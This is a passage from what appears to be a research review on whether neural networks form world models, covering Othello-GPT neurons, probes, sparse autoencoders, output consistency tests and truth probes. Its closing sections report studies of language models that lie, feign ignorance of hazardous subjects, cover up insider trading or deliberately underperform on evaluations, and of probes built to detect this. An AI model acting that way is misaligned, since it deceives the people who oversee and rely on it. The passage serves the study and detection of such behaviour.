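| white, white, black | B4 and C4 | theirs, theirs, theirs | right on all three |
| white, black, white | B4 | theirs, theirs, mine | wrong on D4 |
| black, white, black | none | theirs, mine, theirs | wrong on C4 |
| white, empty, black | none | mine, empty, theirs | inactive |

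The rule ignores colour, but the neuron is still active for every capture on this line, because black can only capture along it if B4 holds a white disc and C4 holds another disc. The neuron is also active in some cases without a capture, such as the one in the third row. Since the finished board is more than 99% accurate, other components must correct most of these mistakes.

Lin and colleagues also found neurons in layers 4 to 6 that respond to patterns making a particular move legal. They called the whole collection of rules a "bag of heuristics" because each one covers only a few squares and may be only approximate.

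### Extracting the rules automatically

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* extends this to every neuron. For each one, the researchers trained a decision tree on 6,000 games to predict the neuron's activation. A decision tree asks a series of yes-no questions, in this case up to four, about the state of each square, the latest move and the discs it flipped. The paths that end in a high activation give the neuron's rule. For example, a neuron that detects when C1 is legal along a diagonal might have two such paths:

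- C1 is empty, D2 is theirs and E3 is mine
- C1 is empty, D2 and E3 are theirs, and F4 is mine.

In layer 5, the trees predicted 913 of the 2,048 neurons with an R² above 0.7. Simpler methods, such as a weighted sum of a few board features, did worse. Some of the other neurons may follow rules that need more than four questions. Capturing three discs in a row, for example, involves five squares. Others may not follow local rules at all. The paper cites work by Maar (2025) on circuits that local rules don't describe, which carry changes of ownership from one move to the next.

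A rule for when a neuron is active doesn't fully explain what the neuron does. Of the four neurons whose trees best matched "G2 was just flipped", two wrote "G2 is theirs" and the other two had other functions related to G2.

When the researchers replaced the well-predicted neurons with the outputs of their trees, the network still predicted legal moves accurately. When they removed these neurons or fixed them at their average values, accuracy fell sharply, especially for layers 5 and 6.

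They then tested whether individual neurons behave as their rules predict. For each square, they chose two patterns that make a move there legal, one on a diagonal and one on a row or column. They removed the neurons matched to one pattern and compared positions where only that pattern made the move legal with positions where only the other did. The table shows how often the square's probability fell below a given share of its original value.

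| Fell below | Targeted pattern | Other pattern | Targeted, 48 outer squares | Other, 48 outer squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of original | 28.7% | 9.4% | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| 5% of original | 19.1% | 6.2% | 23.9% | 4.0% |
| 1% of original | 5.8% | 1.5% | 7.7% | 0.8% |

The effect is three to four times as large for the targeted pattern, or four to ten times without the 12 squares around the centre. The researchers excluded these squares after seeing poor results for them, so the figures for all 60 squares are more reliable. Even in the best case, the square kept more than a tenth of its probability about two thirds of the time. Either the trees missed some relevant neurons or the network has other ways of predicting the same move.

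### Whether a bag of rules is a world model

The phrase "bag of heuristics" suggests the opposite of a world model, and the finding is evidence against the idea that Othello-GPT uses one general rule for captures. A short Othello program would use the same rule everywhere to follow each line from a new disc. Othello-GPT seems to have learned captures separately for different squares and directions, so a rule it rarely needed in training could be missing or wrong.

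A transformer with eight layers can't run a loop of arbitrary length, but it doesn't need to for Othello. Only 960 patterns make a move legal, counting every combination of playable square, direction and length of captured run. A network with one neuron for each pattern would have the exact rule for legal moves, and layers 5 and 6 together have 4,096 neurons. Relying on stored patterns wouldn't mean that the network doesn't track the board, since many chess programs track the board and still look up the squares a piece attacks in a precomputed table.

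The neurons for legal moves respond to combinations of "mine", "theirs" and "empty", which earlier layers have computed from the list of moves. Editing those states changes the predicted moves correctly, even on boards that no legal game can reach. The local rules therefore seem to implement a board model. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* reaches a similar conclusion. Rules that led directly from the list of moves to the legal moves, without using the board, would be better evidence against a world model.

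From about move 30 on, Nanda and colleagues could often read the legal moves from an earlier layer than the complete board, so the network may have some rules of this kind. This could also happen because the network doesn't need the whole board, so they repeated the comparison with only 90% of the squares, and then with only the squares needed to make each legal move legal. They could still often read the moves from an earlier layer than those squares.

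The network might combine "empty" with a simpler feature, such as whether a square is surrounded by the player's own discs. The board probes also become less accurate at this stage. Nanda and colleagues couldn't tell whether the network stops computing an exact board because it has a shortcut, or learned the shortcut because computing the board is difficult.

### How the board is stored

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* tested whether the model holds a second copy of the board. For each square, it trained a probe on the activations after layer 5, removed the two directions the probe relied on, and trained a new probe on what was left. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, and the paper concludes that the representation is unique. The test only covers linear copies in the same activation, so the activations for earlier moves may hold others. The 33% is also lower than the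 roughly 46% that always answering "empty" would score, possibly because the paper gave the three states equal weight.

A linear probe for the whole board has 192 directions, one for each of the three states of 64 squares. Nothing in such a list connects "A1 is mine" with "A2 is mine" or with "A1 is empty". Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, tested whether the directions are made of shared parts. Their probe learns a vector r for each square, a vector f for each state, and a linear map that turns an activation into a matrix B. The score for state c on square s is

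rₛᵀ B f_c

Suppose a board has two squares, with vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and f is 1 for "mine" and −1 for "theirs". If B is the column (1, −1), the first square scores 1 for "mine" and −1 for "theirs", and the second scores the reverse. B therefore encodes a board with "mine" on the first square and "theirs" on the second.

If each square's vector had 64 entries, this probe could store the 192 directions in another form, so Lee and colleagues mostly used 52 entries for squares and 2 for states. The probe was still about 99% accurate, with only 57.5% as many parameters as the linear probe. When they compressed the linear probe to the same size by keeping only its strongest directions, it was 85% accurate.

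The vectors for squares also reflect the layout of the board. About 60% of the vectors nearest to a square's vector belonged to neighbouring squares on the board. The number of rows and columns between two squares explained 54% of the variation in how similar their vectors were. Part of this comes from the game, since the states of nearby squares are related. When the researchers replaced the network's activations with random codes for the same boards, the distance between squares still explained 24% of the variation.

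The directions for nearby squares are evidently related in a way that board positions alone don't explain. This may be because neighbouring squares appear in many of the same local rules. Lee and colleagues don't claim, however, that the network itself combines square vectors with colour vectors.

### Sparse autoencoders

All of these methods require someone to decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns, without labels, to rewrite each activation x as a sum of a few features from a large set. Du, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, trained theirs to minimise

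‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

where x̂ is the reconstructed activation and h lists the strength of each feature. The second term keeps most strengths at or near zero. If the network stores a board, features such as "C4 is mine" should appear among the learned ones.

The first results were discouraging, with Huben and colleagues reporting in 2024 that sparse autoencoders found only 9 of 180 board-state features in OthelloGPT. Karvonen and others then designed measures for testing sparse autoencoders on board games, including coverage and reconstruction, and Cao and colleagues applied them to eight autoencoder designs, each with 8,192 features. Coverage is the average F1 score of the best single feature for each board property, such as "C4 is mine". For reconstruction, each feature is labelled with the properties it reliably predicts, and the board is rebuilt from the labels of all the active features.

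| Method | Measure | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | accuracy | 0.994 |
| Tensor-product probe | accuracy | 0.992 |
| Sparse autoencoders, all labelled features | reconstruction F1 | 0.464 to 0.938 |
| Sparse autoencoders, best single features | coverage | up to about 0.5 |

Accuracy and F1 aren't directly comparable, but the best sparse autoencoder clearly captures most of the board and the worst misses a lot of it. The coverage score understates performance because empty squares always score zero, which caps it at 0.667. A score of 0.5 therefore means an average F1 of about 0.75 on the remaining properties. Both measures need labels to identify the features after training, so choosing a design still depends on having those labels.

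Du and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoders give a clearer picture than linear probes. In their Othello network, features in the first layer responded mainly to corners and edges, while features in later layers responded more to the centre, where discs flip often. But they didn't score the two methods on the same task. For the autoencoders, they counted features that predicted a square's state, and for the probes, they counted neurons whose weights resembled the probe's.

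Du and colleagues also looked for features that represent stability, meaning that a disc can't be flipped for the rest of the game. One feature in the second layer predicted stability on a corner square with an AUROC of 0.95. But a corner disc is always stable, so the feature only has to detect that the corner is occupied. Their definition also counts any edge disc next to a stable disc as stable, even if the two discs differ in colour, although black can still flip a white disc next to a black corner. The features varied between two training runs, and Du and colleagues acknowledge that the features may represent arrangements of corners and edges instead of stability.

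### Illegal moves

Othello-GPT was trained only on legal games, so its training did not directly require a feature for illegal moves. Cao and colleagues looked for such a feature by replacing a single move in a game with an illegal one. The new move either landed on an occupied square, trapped no opposing pieces, or would have been legal only for the other player. A linear probe on the activation for that move distinguished legal from illegal moves 89% of the time. A second probe classified moves as legal or as one of the three kinds of violation with 78% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing.

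The second probe was worst at recognising moves to occupied squares, which is surprising because that is the simplest rule to check. The way the network detects empty squares may explain this weakness. If attention heads only copy the fact that someone has played A4, a second A4 adds little new information.

Cao and colleagues also tried a detector that needs no labelled illegal moves. It measures how far the activation moves from one turn to the next, ‖z_t − z_{t−1}‖, relative to the usual distance at that stage of a game. The activation tended to move less after illegal moves. The detector's AUROC was 0.68 overall, 0.76 for moves that trapped nothing and 0.60 for moves to occupied squares. Measuring the turn-to-turn distance in the features of one sparse autoencoder instead raised the overall AUROC to 0.75.

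The detector is too weak to be useful in practice, since 37% of legal moves also exceeded its best threshold. It may also be detecting how much of the board changes rather than whether a move is legal, because a move that flips nothing leaves the network less to update. Cao and colleagues didn't edit the activations, so it's unclear whether the network uses any of this information.

### Attention and MLPs in the truth direction

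*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, measures what each component adds along a truth direction in 14 models with up to about 3 billion weights. It uses 250 pairs of statements that differ in one word, such as "The Sun is a star." and "The Sun is a planet." The truth direction is the one along which the two activations in a pair, measured at the full stop, differ most.

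Truth was easiest to read around the middle layers. At each model's best layer, attention output alone separated true from false better than MLP output alone. In Llama-3.2-3B, for example, the AUROC was 0.89 for attention and 0.81 for the MLP.

When Vicidomini fitted the truth direction to activations from just before the MLP, attention usually wrote towards truth and the MLP against it. One of the two models that route each token to different MLPs was an exception. In an earlier measurement, the MLPs had seemed to write towards truth at the best layer and against it one layer later. Vicidomini had fitted that direction to activations that already included the MLP's output, so this output partly determined the direction used to measure it.

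Vicidomini then switched off either the MLPs or attention in the three layers after the best one, and refitted the direction at the end. The table gives the AUROC for five of the nine models tested.

| Model | Before the three layers | After, unchanged | After, without MLPs | After, without attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.59 |
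| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Phi-2 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.63 |

Truth stayed readable in all nine models without the MLPs. The MLPs make truth harder to read, but little of this effect comes from output that directly opposes the truth signal. When Vicidomini removed only the part of an MLP's output that lay along the truth direction, the AUROC rose in 17 of 18 tests, by 0.014 on average. Removing a random direction had no effect. Removing only the rest of the output made truth harder to read in three models, so later layers seem to use some of that output to rebuild the truth signal.

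This direction probably doesn't represent truth in general. All the pairs are affirmative, and in a separate test on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a direction fitted to affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.98 on other affirmative statements and 0.08 on negated ones. Attention may therefore be adding a signal closer to "these words belong together", as in the mechanism Ravfogel and colleagues proposed. The models also completed only 26% to 42% of a sample of such facts correctly, so for many pairs they may not have learned which statement was true.

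### What a similar account of geography would need

For geography, Gurnee and Tegmark found individual neurons that track places, but they did not trace how a model gets from the tokens of a name to a location. For "Iowa's Dallas County", that would mean identifying the heads that move information from "Iowa" to the last token and the neurons that then write a latitude. The methods used on Othello-GPT could help, because the output of a linear probe for latitude is also a sum of one term per component.

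They could also help settle whether the model represents location with coordinates or with a set of regional features. If latitude is the sum of many regional features, then decision trees given only a place's country or state should predict the activations of the neurons that write latitude. If the model has coordinates, the activations of some of those neurons should vary smoothly within countries and across their borders.

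## Whether the outputs fit one consistent world

A network could store a representation of the board and use it, yet still output moves that don't all fit the same board. Several studies therefore leave out the activations and test whether a network's outputs are consistent with a single set of states and rules.

The usual output test checks whether the network's most probable next move is legal, and Othello-GPT's almost always is. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows that a program can score highly on this test without any information about the board. Its example is a version of Connect Four with seven columns that hold 1,000 discs each, played until the board is full. A program that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 ignores the board, but its moves are legal in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely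 full.

### Same state, same continuations

Vafa and colleagues base their tests on the Myhill-Nerode theorem, a 1950s result about systems with a finite number of states and fixed rules. If two histories lead to the same state, the same continuations are legal after both. Otherwise, some continuation is legal after only one of them, though it may be many moves long.

Suppose a board has a left column (L) and a right column (R), each with room for two discs, and a network rejects a column only when the last two moves both went there. The table shows which pairs of further moves are possible.

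| History | Discs on left and right | Legal continuations | Network's continuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| L, R | 1 and 1 | LR, RL | LL, LR, RL |
| R, L | 1 and 1 | LR, RL | LR, RL, RR |
| L, L | 2 and 0 | RR | RL, RR |

After all three histories, the network is right about which single moves are legal next. Its mistakes appear only one move later.

The compression test compares histories that lead to the same state. The first two histories in the table lead to the same board, but the network allows LL only after the first, so this pair scores 0. A pair with no such difference scores 1.

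The distinction test compares histories that lead to different states, such as the first and third. The shortest continuations that are legal only after the first are L and RL. The network allows L only after the first history but allows RL after both, so its recall is 1/2. Precision is the fraction of the differences the network makes that are real. The only difference it makes here is L, which is real, so its precision is 1. A program that allowed every move would pass every compression test but have a recall of 0, so both tests are needed.

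Real networks give every move some probability, so Vafa and colleagues count a move as allowed if its probability is above 1%. They can't check every continuation, so they sample 30 for each pair in the compression test and count any difference as a failure.

### Taxi routes in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on routes between the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides. Each route was a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions. The networks never received the city's map, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One network was trained on shortest routes, one on "noisy" shortest routes computed after random changes to street lengths, and one on random walks through the city.

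| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe for current intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The first network produced the true shortest route for 97% of new pairs of start and destination. Its low recall may partly reflect its training. A network that predicts shortest routes should give a low probability to legal turns that lead away from the destination, and the test counts those turns as rejected.

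This excuse doesn't apply to the random-walk network, which tells different states apart almost perfectly but still fails half of the compression tests. However, the compression test is very strict. If the 30 sampled continuations average 40 turns each, there are 1,200 chances to find a difference, so a difference at one turn in 1,700 would make half of the pairs fail. The compression score also depends on the probability threshold. When Vafa and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.01%, the random-walk network's score rose to 0.79, while its precision and recall stayed at 1.00 and 0.97.

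To examine the networks' errors, Vafa and colleagues tried to reconstruct the map implied by 6,400 routes from each network. Their algorithm used real streets wherever it could and added a false one only when a route required it. For the random-walk network, the resulting map included streets that were labelled north-west but led east, and many that would have to pass over other streets. As a control, they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate, which produced a map much closer to the real one. The network's errors are therefore worse than occasional mistakes in reporting a correct map. But the algorithm chose where to put the false streets, so they show only where the outputs are inconsistent, and nothing suggests that the network represents these streets internally.

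The networks also differed in how well they handled detours. The researchers replaced the network's choice at each turn, with a fixed probability, by a random legal one that still left a way to reach the destination. The shortest-route network completed 99% of routes when there were no detours, 69% when the probability was 1%, and 8% when it was 10%. Its training routes average about 40 turns, so a 1% probability would put detours in only about a third of routes. About a third failed, so a single detour was usually enough to make a route fail. The random-walk network still completed 97% of routes when half of its turns were replaced.

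### Othello after random and championship games

Vafa and colleagues ran the same tests on the two Othello networks that Li and colleagues had released.

| Training games | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Legal games, no detours | Legal games, 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Championship | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 100% | 5% |
| Random | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 100% | 97% |

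The network trained on random games passes nearly all the output tests, while the one trained on championship games fails badly. The random-game network also gave the best results in probing and editing experiments, so the output tests support those results. Nanda and colleagues' linear probes and the studies of local rules used the random-game network, so their results don't necessarily apply to the championship network.

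Random training data might help because it covers unusual positions and because every legal move is about equally likely to appear. The random-game network also trained on far more games, which might explain its advantage instead. For taxi routes, the amount of data is a less likely explanation, because the noisy-route network trained on about ten times as many routes as the shortest-route network and had many more weights, but was no more consistent.

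Vafa and colleagues applied the same tests to several ordinary language models, using puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it usually accepted some further clue after one set and rejected it after the other, which gave it a compression score of 0.21. These models are from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may well do better.

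### How networks generalise from a few examples

A network might represent the board but use that representation only to predict moves. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested how trained networks learn new tasks. A few examples of a new task can fit many possible rules, and a network's inductive bias is its tendency to learn some of these rules rather than others. A network that relies on the board should learn rules that depend only on the board.

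For Othello, the researchers gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned a copy of the network on 100 examples. They repeated this 100 times with new labels. One score measures how often move orders that lead to the same board get the same prediction, and another measures how independent the predictions for different boards are. For both, 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. The transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 and 0.62. A transformer never trained on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84, so by these measures the Othello training had not helped.

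The second score may be too harsh, because it penalizes a network for giving the same label to two boards that differ by one disc. Those boards match on the other 63 squares, so a network that stores each square separately would tend to label them the same. The first score is harder to dismiss, because two move orders that give the same board should get the same label however the network stores it.

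Vafa and colleagues found that the networks were more likely to treat two different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. When the researchers trained networks to output the board itself, the incorrect boards often still had the correct legal moves. The training objective may explain this, since it rewards only information that helps to predict moves.

However, training on Othello helped with more natural questions about the board. For example, the transformer's accuracy on whether black or white has more discs was 95.6%, compared with 75.4% without that training. All five architectures improved on all three questions of this kind. The trained networks therefore contain useful information about the board, even if they don't base every new rule on it.

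In the same study, a transformer trained on simulated planetary orbits predicted positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. The researchers then trained it to predict gravitational force and searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. They got a different, meaningless formula for each of five samples. When they ran the same search on a simple predictor that had the true masses and distances, they got Newton's law every time. The test is partly unfair, because the force depends on the planet's mass, and a light planet's orbit reveals almost nothing about that mass. But the transformer also predicted forces in our solar system poorly when the researchers had rescaled those forces to remove the effect of mass.

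### Legal games that lead to illegal moves

Balogh and Jelasity used a stricter standard for chess. They call a network sound if it never predicts an illegal move after a legal game. To find illegal predictions, they had adversaries play white against the network. The most effective adversary tried every legal move and picked the one that made the network most likely to reply illegally.

None of their 24 networks was sound, although those trained on the largest datasets played legal moves at least 99.75% of the time in ordinary games. The adversary succeeded in 97% of games against the network trained to predict the next move on 10 million random games. In more than half of these successes, the network wrongly predicted that the game was over. It made an illegal move in 44.5% of games.

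The network trained on 16 million human games from Lichess seemed more robust, as the same adversary succeeded just under 40% of the time. But when each game began with 60 random moves, the adversary succeeded 86% of the time. Familiar positions had apparently protected the network, much as familiar routes had protected the taxi network until it had to take a detour.

Balogh and Jelasity also tested whether these errors come from a wrong internal board. They used another adversary, which chose moves to make a board probe as inaccurate as possible. If the network relied on the board that the probe reads, this should have caused many illegal moves, but the adversary often did worse than one that moved at random. On the network trained on 10 million random games, it succeeded 54% of the time, compared with 67% for the random adversary. When networks trained on the largest datasets made illegal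 moves against the probe-based adversary, only 2% to 19% of those moves, depending on the network, would have been legal on the probe's board, so the probe usually had the relevant squares right.

Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the board has little causal role in most of their networks. But they probed only the last layer, and any computation that turns a board into legal moves must have happened by then. The board the probe reads could be left over from earlier layers that used it. Karvonen's chess probes, by comparison, were most accurate about three quarters of the way through the network. Editing the board at several layers of Balogh and Jelasity's networks would be a better test.

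Training a network and a board probe together didn't help either. On the largest datasets, the probe became more than 99.9% accurate, but the network was hardly any more resistant to the adversaries.

### Training a network to report the board

*Chess-World-Model* trains networks to output the board, which avoids the question of whether a network uses its representation of the board. After every move, the network outputs 75 labels, covering all 64 squares and details such as whose turn it is and whether castling is still possible. An answer counts as correct only if all 75 labels are right.

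The networks were trained on 10 million human games. The largest, with about 40 million weights, were right for 99.95% to 99.99% of positions in new human games. In random legal games of the same length, they were right 96.6% to 99.0% of the time. In random games played to the end, which tend to be longer, the best network was right about 80% of the time and the worst 61%. The rules are the same in all three tests, so even networks trained on the correct board partly learn what human games usually look like.

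### Descriptions of places outside the training area

For geography, Chu and colleagues trained their three language models further on Airbnb descriptions of Los Angeles and London, then tested them on parts of each city left out of the training. This is like holding out a country when training a probe, except that it tests what the model writes. They compared giving the location as coordinates written in text, where nearby places may have quite different digits, with giving it as a list of 144 numbers that changes smoothly with distance.

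The scores below are for gpt-oss-20b in Los Angeles. They measure how close in meaning a description is to the real one.

| Method | Locations in the training data | Regions left out |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates as text | 0.558 | 0.533 |
| Smooth encoding | 0.556 | 0.552 |
| Copying descriptions from the four nearest training locations | | 0.521 |

With text coordinates, the model did about as well as with the smooth encoding on places it had seen, but noticeably worse on new ones. In both cases it did better than copying from the nearest listings, so it had learned something more general than a list of places. But the differences are small, and the smooth encoding helped the other two models less. A vague description that suits most of the city might also score better than a copied one with the wrong details.

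Chu and colleagues also added the generated descriptions to the training data of a separate model that locates places from text. In London, the best set of descriptions raised the share of places the model located to within 1% of the city's area from 55.1% to 56.0%, while copied descriptions raised it to 55.5%. A model's knowledge of geography can therefore extend a little beyond the locations it was trained on, but it evidently depends on how the model receives the coordinates.

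### How an accurate probe and inconsistent outputs can coexist

Part of the explanation is arithmetic, because probe accuracy is usually an average over squares. If a probe is right about each square 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all 64 squares right only 53% of the time. At 99.6% per square, that rises to only 77%. A long game also gives a network many chances to make an illegal move, and one is enough to fail.

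A probe also tests only whether the board can be read from an activation. The activation may also contain the order of the moves, and later layers can respond to that order too. Two histories that lead to the same board could then produce different predictions, even if a probe reads both boards perfectly. The compression test detects such differences. The random-walk taxi network fits this pattern, since a probe could identify the current intersection 99% of the time.

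Errors can also arise after the network has worked out the board, for example from a faulty local rule. Researchers usually test probes on the same kind of games the network trained on, whereas detours and adversaries lead to positions it has rarely seen.

Someone who believes these networks have world models can reply that rare failures mean the model is imperfect, not absent. A street map with a few mistakes is still a map, and people who know the rules of chess sometimes make illegal moves. Searching for mistakes with an adversary also reveals little about how common they are. This reply is convincing for the Othello network trained on random games, which makes very few errors even after many detours and whose moves change correctly when researchers edit its internal representation of the board.

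The reply is much less convincing when one unexpected turn makes most routes fail, or when a network almost always treats two move histories differently even though they lead to the same board. These failures aren't rare once the network leaves familiar routes or openings. The random-walk taxi network is harder to judge because it copes well with detours, but its errors don't look like random slips on an otherwise correct map. It may have learned accurate local maps that don't fit together everywhere. Checking whether its errors cluster around particular intersections would help test this. Vafa and colleagues found one such pattern in the shortest-route network, which did worse on the compression test at intersections with more two-way streets.

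## Truth probes on models made to state falsehoods

A language model that has learned the correct answer can still write a false one because of its prompt or training. If a truth direction still separates true from false statements then, it tracks what the model has learned and not just what it is about to write. Burns and colleagues used misleading prompts, but these barely changed most models' answers, so the results couldn't show whether the direction tracked what the models had learned.

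### Mistakes, lies and deception

Suppose a model writes that Sydney is the capital of Australia. It may have learned this from bad training data. It may have learned that the capital is Canberra and be following an instruction to lie. Or training may have taught it to give this answer to this question without connecting the answer to anything else it has learned about Australia. A probe for what the model has learned should classify the sentence as true in the first case and false in the second, but it's unclear what it should do in the third.

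Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, define a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false. They note that everyday usage normally also requires an intent to deceive. Unlike a truth probe, a deception probe should therefore also flag true statements chosen to mislead. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) argues that earlier honesty benchmarks often fail to distinguish a lack of knowledge from active deception.

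Even a truth probe that works perfectly will miss a model's error if the model has thoroughly learned a plausible falsehood. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 invented documents supporting a single false claim, and repeated this for claims of varying plausibility. When the claim was plausible, such as a wrong account of how Roman concrete repairs itself, the model often used it in related tasks, and its activations resembled those for genuine knowledge. The activations remained distinguishable from those for genuine knowledge when the claim contradicted basic science, such as an inverse-cube law of gravity.

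### Models trained to err for Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, created models that give wrong answers on cue. They fine-tuned eight language models, with up to 12 billion weights, on each of 12 sets of two-choice questions. The training answers were correct if the prompt contained the name "Alice" and followed a systematic error if it contained "Bob". On addition problems, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he accepts 21 + 34 = 65 and rejects the correct answer, 55. When asked whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, he only checks whether the second contains a word like "not".

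Mallen and colleagues trained probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. On Alice's prompts the model gives the correct answer, so a probe could learn to detect either the correct answer or the model's answer. The two often differ on Bob's prompts. The researchers scored the probes against the correct answers and, as in Garg's headroom calculation, calculated how much of the gap between a floor and a ceiling each probe recovered. The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers on Bob's prompts, and the ceiling is that of a probe trained to predict correct answers on Alice's prompts. For the last column below, they trained the probes only on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest.

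| Probe | Gap recovered, all questions | Gap recovered, easy to hard |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 89% | 75% |
| Difference of means on contrast pairs | 85% | 72% |
| Logistic regression | 81% | 68% |
| Difference of means | 76% | 69% |
| CCS | 66% | 54% |

This is good evidence that the models still represented the correct answer while giving the wrong one. For addition that may not be surprising, because a model probably has to work out the true sum to find Bob's version. But Bob's rule for pairs of sentences doesn't require the correct answer, and the best probe still recovered 98% of the gap on that task.

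Probes on middle layers usually followed the correct answer, whereas those on later layers sometimes followed the model's output. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer where a probe did nearly as well on Alice's prompts as at its best layer. The correct answer could still be read from the last layer, where a probe trained on Bob's own prompts with correct labels had an AUROC of 0.862, almost the same as for Alice (0.867). But training a probe only on Alice's prompts doesn't favor a direction that predicts the correct answer over one that predicts the model's output.

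CCS needs no labels, so in principle it could also be trained on Bob's prompts. But when it was trained on everyone's questions, it recovered only 15% of the gap on Bob's hard questions. Varying the wording of the prompts also made CCS unreliable on Mistral 7B, but barely affected logistic regression on contrast pairs.

Bob's errors are easier to study than most lies because a single name triggers them, nothing in training rewards the model for hiding what it has learned, and the same model has to answer correctly for Alice. Mallen and colleagues describe a harder case, in which a model never tracks the truth but gives wrong answers only to questions that people can't check. Probes trained on checkable questions could then learn to detect something other than truth without anyone noticing.

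### Probes for strategic deception

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built linear probes to catch models that deceive in pursuit of a goal. According to *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026), one version of the training data presents the same true scientific statements twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be dishonest. Logistic regression learns to distinguish the two cases using the activations for all but the last five of the statement's tokens. Since the statements are true both times, the probe can learn from this data only how the instruction affects the activations, not whether a statement is true. Another version uses short role-play scenarios in which a character has a reason to tell the truth or to deceive someone.

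The tests used responses that models wrote themselves in situations that encouraged lying, such as covering up insider trading or deliberately doing badly on an evaluation. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probes caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a 1% false-alarm rate. Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, found a discrepancy in the published code for setting the threshold, and measured 73.2% after correcting it. Even a 1% false-alarm rate is high if deception is rare. If 100 of 100,000 responses were deceptive, the corrected probe would catch about 73 and also flag 999 honest ones.

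Probes of this kind also do little better than chance at detecting some answers counted as lies. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.3-70B science and maths questions, then asked them again, adding a note from a supposed expert with a doctorate who favoured a particular answer. They counted a switch to the expert's answer as a sycophantic lie. Probes trained on other kinds of true and false statement had an AUROC of about 0.55 on these answers, where 0.5 is chance. But the note may have changed the model's estimate of what is true. If so, the model hasn't lied, and a truth probe should not flag its answer.

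### Denials of knowledge

*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025) is a much broader test, with seven datasets containing 72,863 lies and honest responses that four open models wrote. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes trained on honest and dishonest instructions were close to chance on most of these datasets at a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary responses.

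In the hardest dataset, the model denies knowing the answers to questions about hazardous subjects, though it has shown elsewhere that it can answer them. On Llama-3.3-70B, the benchmark's probe had an AUROC of 0.12, so it usually ranked the honest replies as more deceptive than the lies. A probe trained the same way on the middle layer ranked the replies well, but detected none of the lies at the benchmark's threshold.

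These replies are easy to rank well because 125 of Llama's 139 lies are denials of knowledge. Checking only whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916 without any activations. Al Zami and colleagues therefore looked at replies that consist of exactly the same sentence, "I do not know the answer." For Llama, 78 of these were lies and 112 were honest. They tested directions computed from role-played honest and deceptive characters. On Llama and Qwen, the main directions did no better on these replies than random directions can.

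They then tried a direction for knowledge instead of honesty. They had Claude Opus write 60 questions that the model can answer and 60 that nobody can answer, added the same denial after each question, and subtracted one group's average activation from the other's. This direction separated the lies from the identical honest denials on two of the four models, narrowly on a third, and not on the last. At least some models therefore seem to represent whether they can answer a question while denying that they can. The direction may still partly reflect the type of question, since a text classifier could tell the two groups apart 95% of the time, and 86% in a more closely matched set.

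### Role-play and obedience

A model playing a flat-earther writes falsehoods that its character believes. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested whether this affects truth probes. They scaled probe scores so that the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. When they fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to answer as historical figures, it identified itself as the character 98% of the time, but its scores for outdated beliefs rose by only 0.05. It defended those beliefs when challenged just 14% of the time. Scores rose more in a model with emergent misalignment, in which training on narrowly harmful examples leads to much broader misbehaviour. Its scores for falsehoods that deny or excuse historical atrocities rose by 0.28, and it defended false claims 56% of the time.

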